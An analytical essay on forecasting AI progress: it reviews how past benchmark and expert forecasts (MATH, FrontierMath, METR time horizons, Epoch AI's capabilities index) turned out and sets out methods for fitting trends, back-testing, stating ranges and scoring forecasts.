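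Mathematicians have also taken up AI quickly. In August 2026, 25% of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. An acknowledgment may mean that AI found the central proof or that it tidied the English, and authors may have become more willing to mention it. But the rise is large, and these mathematicians were using AI on problems they chose themselves. The rise also suggests that use can jump once models become useful enough, so a year of slow adoption is a weak reason to predict another.

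### A constant discount or a widening gap?

If AI performance on real work lags behind test performance by a constant factor, a forecaster can keep the test's growth rate and shift the dates later. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the 18-fold gap at a 50% success rate means a delay of 15 months, and Naam's 33-fold gap means a delay of 18 months. Such a delay matters a great deal for planning next year's staffing but makes little difference to a ten-year forecast.

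A widening gap is worse, because the test then also gives the wrong growth rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and the March and October success rates support this at the 80% level. The implied horizon there grew by a factor of only 1.3 in seven months, whereas a 3.6-month doubling time would have given a factor of 3.8. But a change of two percentage points in the success rate can change the 80% horizon by 40%.

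The implied horizon at a 50% success rate grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the growth on METR's tests but faster than METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months. If the difference persisted for two years, the horizon at OpenAI would grow from 2 hours 13 minutes to about one and a half working weeks, compared with more than five weeks if it grew as fast as on the tests.

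It is doubtful that the difference is real. Researchers were giving agents more ambitious tasks during those months, which would slow the recorded growth even if the agents improved as fast as they did on METR's tests. More monitoring, however, would have sped it up. The maintainer study is consistent with a constant proportion, and the Remote Labor Index rose about as steeply as a mathematics benchmark. For well-specified work, the better first guess is therefore a roughly constant discount on test results, with some weight on the slower five-month doubling. For work that requires judgment, there is no trend to discount yet, because METR's new tasks and the research proposals each give a single set of results. Medicine similarly has only a few trials of how patients fare with a chatbot.

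Companies could narrow the uncertainty fairly cheaply. If OpenAI kept a few hundred of the tasks that its researchers delegated in March, restored the code to its March state, and gave the same tasks to each new model, changes in what researchers delegate could no longer affect the growth rate. OpenAI could also have people attempt the tasks that every model fails, which would show how many were impossible.

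## How earlier forecasts turned out

For years, forecasters have predicted the benchmark scores AI would reach by specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare their methods with the results.

### The 2021 forecasts of MATH scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group at the University of California, Berkeley had created the MATH benchmark, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 per question by predicting the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They typically worked from base rates, past trends and expert opinion, and gave a probability distribution for each score.

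The best model solved 6.9% of MATH when forecasters predicted that the score would be 12.7% in June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, they predicted 57% and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters also expected somewhat too little progress on a video test, and somewhat too much on recognizing images altered to fool the model.

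Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a forecast with no such limit, and the group put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile for 2026, four years later. A reader of Steinhardt's post noted a similar earlier jump on LAMBADA, a language test, where scores rose from 7% to 49% within a year of its release.

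The size of the error was also partly due to luck. Google released Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. If Google had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. When scores jump like this, a single deadline is a poor test of a forecaster's central estimate, but the forecasters were still wrong to give a jump almost no probability.

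In July 2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He looked at overall trends, but also listed changes that could raise the MATH score, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each might add. The actual MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) concluded that he had identified most of the causes of improvement but had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, was slightly more accurate than he was. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put MMLU far too low.

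Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH, but this score wouldn't have counted even if it had come earlier, because the forecasting question didn't allow calculators.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

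| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four. Some of the experts' advantage may have come from following the news. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva, which was released during that stage, had already reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters failed to anticipate Minerva and that more of the experts may have known about it in time.

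The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the extrapolation either.

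This result supports trend lines less than it seems to. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and many concerned rare events or slowly changing quantities, which simple rules can predict well. When the 2021 contest began, forecasters had almost no trend in MATH scores to extrapolate, and none for a first Olympiad gold medal.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI helped to analyze the results:

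| | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
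| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

The overall FrontierMath forecast was very close to the actual result, but it contained two errors. OpenAI announced o3, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%, while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The starting point was also wrong, because the 25% came from OpenAI's own test and o3 never scored above about 19% in Epoch AI's. With the lower figure, forecasters would probably have predicted lower scores and been less accurate.

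Forecasters overestimated how quickly scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise. o3 had raised the record to 71.7%, and some argued that scores quickly approach their ceiling once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, so they predicted scores near 90%, where they expected the ceiling to be. Others pointed out that AI companies work hard to raise this particular score. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and can't fully explain why the record had reached only 80.9% by the deadline. The faulty tasks that OpenAI later found may be part of the reason. Claude Mythos 5 passed 88%, close to the predicted level, within six months of the deadline, though contamination may have helped.

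The forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were 20 points too low. Many forecasters judged the tasks to be hard and did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The record score depends partly on what companies choose to report, but trying to predict this made the forecasts less accurate.

Respondents made their largest error on revenue, which they underestimated. The survey gave a baseline of $4.7 billion, using an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to the correct baseline gives $21.8 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold. Respondents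 overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and a little over a third did. On average across the five benchmarks, about 80% of these intervals contained the result, as they should if well calibrated, but for revenue only 58% did. The benchmarks provide only five tests from one year, however many people answered, and the forecasts could have been much worse in a year with a different mix of models. Respondents predicted scores better than economic effects, probably in part because they had more data on scores. The error in the revenue forecasts also doesn't fit the idea that real effects always lag behind the benchmarks.

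Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so this accuracy was little help in judging whose longer-run forecasts were right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions similarly had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

### Forecasts overtaken before their deadline

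Many recent forecasts are for dates that haven't arrived yet. Because the highest score so far can't fall, a forecast can prove too low before its date, but it can't prove too high until the date arrives. Anyone who checks these forecasts now will therefore find mostly underestimates, even if the forecasters had no bias.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In its first survey, in mid-2025, the median expert predicted that the record on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 would rise from 19% to 31% by the end of the year (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The record reached 40.7%, and the median expert had given about a one-in-four chance of a result at least that high. Experts with high forecasts often cited how fast scores on the MATH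 benchmark had risen, while those with low forecasts thought the period of fastest improvement was over.

The panel also predicted scores of 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, but on the repaired test. It would probably have scored about 50% on the faulty version the experts had in mind. They clearly underestimated how well models would do on sound problems. Their forecast for 2027 has already proved too low for the repaired test, but probably not for the faulty one.

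A forecast about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems, failed even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected a record of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers, about three more than the forecast for 2026. The 95% interval for five out of 15 runs from 15% to 58%.

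In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

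The experts' forecast almost exactly matches METR's old trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours grows to 3.4 hours by the end of December. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows to about 7.5 hours. The experts in effect chose the slower of the two trends, and they expected progress to slow further after that. Even the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030. The superforecasters, who had been the more cautious group in 2022, expected it in 2028.

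Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts had ranked third in the AI Digest survey, made a similar choice in January 2026. The best model then had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. As she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

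Cotra's first forecast was probably too low, but her second may turn out too high. On METR's longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a time horizon of about 40 hours, the top of her original range. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach only about 80 hours by the end of December. The new tasks differ from the old ones, so neither forecast can be scored exactly. If Cotra had extended the 3.6-month trend in January, she would have predicted about 60 hours.

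The *Think Fast* study forecast how hard a question a model can answer without writing out any reasoning, measured as a time horizon. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes.

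That range depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail very long tasks. Astra answered at least 98% of the questions correctly on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to fit a curve. The analysts therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with very long tasks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. On the short-answer benchmarks, this cut the estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. When the analysts instead left out the benchmarks where Astra scored at least 98%, the estimate was nine minutes. All three estimates are above the forecast of seven minutes, so Astra has probably overtaken the forecast, but the size of its lead is much less clear.

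### Forecasts about famous open problems

In 2025 the LEAP experts also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The median expert said 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

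Many of the experts with low forecasts started from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by 2030. The median forecasts for those dates are therefore close to what they would be if AI made no difference to mathematics. Other experts argued that language models lacked the creativity needed, or noted that models solved less than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Some gave low numbers because the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so the 10% reflects doubts about the wording of the question as well as doubts about AI.

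Experts who gave high forecasts often relied on a report that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as the Navier–Stokes problem. The Riemann proof came from a different company, so although these experts' forecasts were closer to the outcome, their reasoning was only partly right.

The most optimistic tenth of the experts gave at least a 44% chance for 2027, so the proof was more than four times as likely under their forecasts as under the median forecast of 10%. The proof therefore favors their view, but it doesn't refute the median forecast, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

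The wording of a question matters a lot on public forecasting sites. In about November 2025, 230 people on Metaculus gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever it was solved (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that the solution be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast is December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. Alpöge guided Claude's approach, so the proof may not count under that wording.

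Companies' own forecasts are often harder to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts that in March 2025 Anthropic told the US government it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The definition included matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI meets this standard in mathematics, but the definition includes no test that would settle whether it does in biology or engineering.

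None of the forecasts described here concerns medical diagnosis. LEAP's medical questions were about research papers and drugs. For example, the median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 5% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2030. Someone forecasting diagnostic scores can use lessons from the mathematics and programming forecasts, but has no comparable record of diagnostic forecasts to check them against.

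### Before and after a new kind of model

The least accurate forecasts were made just before the release of a model that worked in a new way or was much better than its predecessors. The first MATH forecasts came before Minerva, and the early FrontierMath forecasts came before o3. After such a jump, people often expected the next one too soon. In May 2025, five months after o3's announcement, an Epoch AI analyst expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. He later blamed the error on his reaction to o3 and his belief that models would solve the problems in order of their official difficulty.

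Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have brought the 50% time horizon to eight hours by GPT-5's release. METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, and the post concluded that human-level AI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. Six months later, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the fast forecast was only months early.

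Forecasters don't always overreact. The superforecasters of 2022 were still too cautious about MATH after learning of Minerva, while Steinhardt's forecast, made within weeks of Minerva's release, was good. The overestimates were also much smaller than the worst underestimates. The score on SWE-bench Verified was seven points below the median forecast, while the score on MATH was 38 points above its median forecast. A forecaster who allows for errors in either direction will need a range that extends further upwards than downwards, at least while scores are far from the ceiling.

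These cases don't show that people always underestimate AI, because failures make better stories than successes and get written about more. Few people remember the Metaculus crowd's sensible forecast of 1% on *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, in which clearthis and Caracoa asked about a solution before July 2025. Some of the famous failures also overlap. Steinhardt's contest, Samotsvety's forecast and the 2022 tournament all covered MATH, and Minerva's result proved all three wrong, so they should count as closer to one miss than three. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, likewise warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check calibration. The AI Digest survey is better evidence than the famous misses because its organizers chose the questions in advance and published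 every result. Of its five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high.

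## Making a short-range forecast and stating its uncertainty

Several of the worst misses in earlier forecasts had ordinary causes, such as an outdated starting score, a test with faulty tasks, or a range too narrow to allow for a new kind of model. Someone forecasting 6 to 18 months ahead can guard against these by first defining the question and the testing conditions, then choosing a scale, fitting several curves, testing them on past dates, and widening the range in case the trend changes.

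Cotra's forecast of the ECI for the end of 2026 is a useful example because it is simple and its result will soon be known. When she wrote about it on Planned Obsolescence in January, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154, and the record had been rising by 15.5 points a year. She predicted a top score of 169 on 31 December. She gave ranges for her forecasts of METR's time horizon and AI companies' revenue, but not for the ECI.

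### Wording the question

What "an ECI of 169" means depends on who calculates the index and when. Anthropic calculates its own version and reported 162.0 for its newest model in *Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Capabilities*, while Epoch AI reported 164 for Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's index combined 37 benchmarks in January and 41 by June, according to its *Overview*.

A sturdier forecasting target would be the highest ECI that Epoch AI's website lists on 31 December 2026 for a publicly available model. If Epoch AI has moved the scale's fixed points by then, the forecaster would convert the result back to the January scale. If it has dropped the index, the last published value would count.

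Questions about a single benchmark need such rules even more. Cotra calculated that an ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, and lowered this to 80% because progress usually slows near the top of a test. Her estimate of 80% was almost certainly too high for the faulty version she had in mind and too low for the repaired version, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 87%.

The forecast question should also specify the budget, the number of attempts and the scaffold. Otherwise, two forecasters could have predicted 3% and 7% for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős conjectures and both been right.

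### Fitting several curves

The ECI has no maximum, so a straight line is a reasonable first choice. But a forecaster in January 2026 could have drawn more than one line through the same record. The table uses values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which date from about December 2025.

| Assumption about 2026 | Growth in points a year | ECI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
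| The record gains as much as in 2025 | 11.7 | 166 |
| A line through the record-setting reasoning models continues | 13.5 | 169 |
| Epoch AI's published trend continues | 15.5 | 169.5 |
| The pace keeps rising as it had since 2022 | about 20 | 174 |

The forecast in the last row assumes that the pace of growth keeps rising steadily. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The midpoints of those two periods are about two years apart, so a steady rise would have added 3.5 points to the annual pace each year. Growth would then average almost 20 points a year in 2026. Epoch AI warns that its values from before 2023 are very uncertain, so this forecast is the least well supported of the four, although it came closest to the result.

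### Back-testing

To back-test a method, a forecaster picks a past date, applies the method to the data up to that date, and compares the forecast with what happened next. Ho and colleagues did this for September 2024 and found that their straight-line forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date as a near-worst case because the first reasoning models were just coming out.

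One date is too few to show how large the errors usually are. The table below shows results on four dates for the simplest rule, which adds the past year's gain to the current record. It leaves out a Gemini 1.5 Pro score that Epoch AI's December table dates to May 2024, because the version scored came out in September.

| Forecast made | Record then | Gain in the past year | Forecast for a year later | Actual | Error |
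|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 133.0 | 130.0 | −3.0 |
| End of 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 | 133.0 | 142.3 | +9.3 |
| Mid-2024 | 130.0 | 4.2 | 134.2 | 148.8 | +14.6 |
| End of 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 | 158.8 | 154.0 | −4.8 |

The rule's forecasts miss by about eight points on average, or six months of growth at 15.5 points a year. Forecasts made before reasoning models arrived were far too low, and later ones were too high because the rule extrapolated the jump those models caused.

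Even this test is easier than forecasting in real time. The ECI did not exist in 2023, and Epoch AI calculated these values later using benchmarks that did not exist then either. A strict back-test would use only the scores available on each date.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) back-tested six forecasting methods on 38 language models to choose between them. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. Using one of the latter, they forecast that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, when the record was in fact 80.9%. Their back-test used other benchmarks, so it could not have revealed the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

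### From a line to a range

In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a 90% interval of 13 to 18 points a year for the growth rate. Starting from Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154, that gives a range of 167 to 172 for the end of 2026. This range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the starting score, for which Epoch AI's interval was 151.5 to 158.4. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the combined width is √(5² + 6.9²), or about 8.5 points, and the range becomes about 165 to 174.

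Neither version allows for a change of trend. The index's pace had clearly changed once in about four years, which suggests a chance of roughly one in four or five that another change would begin in any given year. If there is a 10% chance that the pace doubles halfway through 2026, which would add almost eight points, and a 10% chance that it halves, which would subtract almost four, the 90% range runs from 164.4 to 177.3. These probabilities are judgments, and a forecaster who thought AI was already speeding up research would have given the doubling a higher probability.

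A forecaster who keeps the narrow range and plans to revise it once a change becomes visible may be misled by false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such changes on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38% of the simulations that had no speed-up, so an alarm from such a method is weak evidence by itself.

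Past errors provide a check that doesn't depend on a statistical model. Adding the smallest and largest errors from the back-test to 169.5 gives a range of 165 to 184. If *n* past errors and the next one all come from the same distribution, the next one falls between the smallest and largest past errors with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). That probability is only 60% with four past errors, and reaching 90% would require 19. The four test periods also overlap, so they provide less information than four separate years would.

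### How the ECI forecast turned out

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, a score of 174. That is five points above the forecast for the end of December, or 3.9 months of growth at 15.5 points a year. On the release date, seven weeks before the deadline, Cotra's line was at only about 167. It would not have reached 174 until late April 2027, so the score came about five and a half months early. Another record before the end of December would make the forecast error larger.

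Epoch AI re-estimated the index several times in between. The September column combines the values Epoch AI used on 1 September with Astra's first score, which comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The last column includes figures from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page from 1 December.

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 | November and December 2026 |
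|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 150.3 | 149.6 | 151 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 155.1 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 166 | 169 |
| Best model | 154.0 | 166 | 174, then 173 |

A record on the index can fall, unlike a record on a single benchmark, and by December the best score was down to 173. The forecast also started about a point too low because the table that showed Gemini 3 Pro in the lead omitted GPT-5.2 Pro, which had come out on 11 December 2025.

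Astra's rise from 166 to 169 matters most. If the re-estimate raised every model near the top by three points, Fable 5.2 would have scored 171 on the September scale, and the forecast would have missed by only two points, or about seven weeks of growth. But Epoch AI may have had few results for Astra at first, in which case the later ones raised only Astra's score. GPT-5.1 rose by only about one point, so a uniform three-point shift seems unlikely.

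The forecast was on track for most of the year, and someone checking it in September would have had no reason to change it. On that month's figures, the record rose from 155.1 in December to 162.5 in June, a rate of 15 points a year. Astra's first score of 166 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line.

Epoch AI published its own range at about that time. It recalculated the trend from 500 resampled versions of the index, added the usual scatter of record-setting models around each line, and took the middle 90% of the results. This gave a range of 164.5 to 174.1 for a new record-setting model in the second week of November. Fable 5.2 scored 174, at the upper edge of that range, even though Epoch AI had eight more months of data than Cotra.

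### Scoring a forecast

A range that contains the result may still be too wide to be useful, since a range of 100 to 300 would have contained it too. The interval score accounts for this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. If the result falls outside a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times its distance from the nearest end.

| 90% range for the end of 2026 | Score if the result is 174 | Score if the result is 173 |
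|---|---|---|
| Growth rate only, 167 to 172 | 45 | 25 |
| Growth rate and starting score, 165.3 to 173.7 | 14 | 8 |
| Also a possible change of trend, 164.4 to 177.3 | 13 | 13 |

The narrowest range scores badly with or without a one-point revision to the index, but the revision changes which of the other two scores better. One result therefore isn't enough to determine how much to widen a range for a possible change of trend. A forecaster needs dozens of scored ranges to learn whether about 90% of them contain the result.

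For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 10% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.81, and a 44% forecast scores 0.31. Forecasters should also score a simple rule on the same questions, such as assuming that the previous year's gain will repeat. Cotra's forecast of 169 missed by five points, while that rule would have missed by eight.

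Correcting a forecast for the previous year's bias can make it less accurate. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark in her forecasts for 2025, with FrontierMath the one large exception. If she had lowered her 2026 forecast to compensate, she would have missed by more.

### Combining forecasts

Averaging several forecasts helps when their errors differ. If *n* forecasts each have a standard error of *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of the average is:

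$$s\sqrt{r+\frac{1-r}{n}}$$

If four forecasts each have a standard error of four points, their average has a standard error of two points when the errors are unrelated, but 3.7 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Benchmark forecasts often have related errors. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, one point above Pimpale and colleagues' forecast, and averaging the two would not have corrected for the faulty tasks.

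METR's time horizons are among the results that Epoch AI uses to calculate the ECI, so a forecaster who finds the same speed-up in both is partly counting the same evidence twice.

Averaging probabilities is a better way to combine forecast ranges than averaging endpoints. Suppose one forecaster expects an ECI of 160 to 165 and another expects 175 to 180. Averaging the endpoints gives 167.5 to 172.5, a range both consider unlikely. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities, so readers can plan for either outcome.

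### From the index to one benchmark

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve that converts an ECI value into an expected score. The same uncertainty in the index can produce very different uncertainty in the expected score, depending on the curve's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively.

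| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% |

An ECI forecast of 145 to 155 corresponds to a range of 19 percentage points on WeirdML and 40 on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 169, the ARC-AGI curve is above 99%, so even a large error in the index would hardly change the score.

Scores also scatter around the curve. Epoch AI's formula for the standard deviation is 2σ√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level. If σ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and 7 points at 85%. So even a perfect forecast of the ECI would leave a wide range of likely scores on a single benchmark. Forecasters can sometimes anticipate the causes of this scatter, such as a company's models being unusually strong at code.

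Repairing a test can also cause forecasting errors. Cotra had matched a FrontierMath score of 85% to an ECI of 169, but Fable 5 scored 87% on the repaired version with an ECI of only about 162.5, so the old curve relating ECI to scores no longer applied. Ho and colleagues suggest that when a benchmark doesn't closely follow general capability, extrapolating its own scores may be better. The ECI is then most useful for new tests with few results.

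### Mathematics, programming and medicine

In mathematics, models have nearly reached the maximum on tests with percentage scores, so forecasters have to predict events or counts. They can give a probability that someone proves a named conjecture by a set date, then evaluate that forecast with the Brier score. They can also predict how many of the Erdős conjectures still open on a given day the best model will resolve within the benchmark's usual limits. Both kinds of question have little past trend to extrapolate, so forecasters should keep their probabilities well away from 0% and 100%.

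For programming, a forecast can extend the trend in the time horizon, and its uncertainty is best stated as a factor. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September 2026 was about 40 hours, or one working week. By September 2027, it would reach about ten working weeks if it doubled every 3.6 months, five weeks if it doubled every five months, and three weeks if it doubled every seven months. If the starting figure could also be wrong by a factor of two, the full range is about one and a half to 20 weeks. Even this wide range excludes both a standstill and a horizon of a year.

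Medicine has too few comparable results to establish a trend. With two past forecast errors, the next one has only a one-in-three chance of falling between them. It makes more sense to forecast the result of one planned comparison, with the cases and the group of doctors specified. Earlier leads of 12 to 47 points give a starting range for such a forecast, but they come from different tests and models, so they are not a reliable measure of the pace of progress.

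In all three fields, performance at work needs a separate forecast from benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the organization's standard for an employee. Forecast errors can also go in opposite directions, as when Cotra overestimated most benchmark scores for 2025 but badly underestimated revenue. A forecaster could ask, for example, whether any model will meet Epoch AI's employee standard by the end of 2027, and should base the answer on workplace results.

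### A checklist for someone else's forecast

1. Which version of the test counts, who runs it, and what happens if they correct or withdraw it?
2. What budget, scaffold and number of attempts does the forecast assume?
3. Is the starting score the latest one, and do all the scores in the trend come from the same release?
4. Could faulty tasks or a low ceiling make the predicted score impossible?
5. How far apart are the forecasts from other reasonable curves, and how did each curve do on past dates?
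6. How much of the range is there to allow for a change of trend?
7. If the forecast is an average, do its parts rely on different evidence?
8. Does a claim about real work have evidence from real work behind it?
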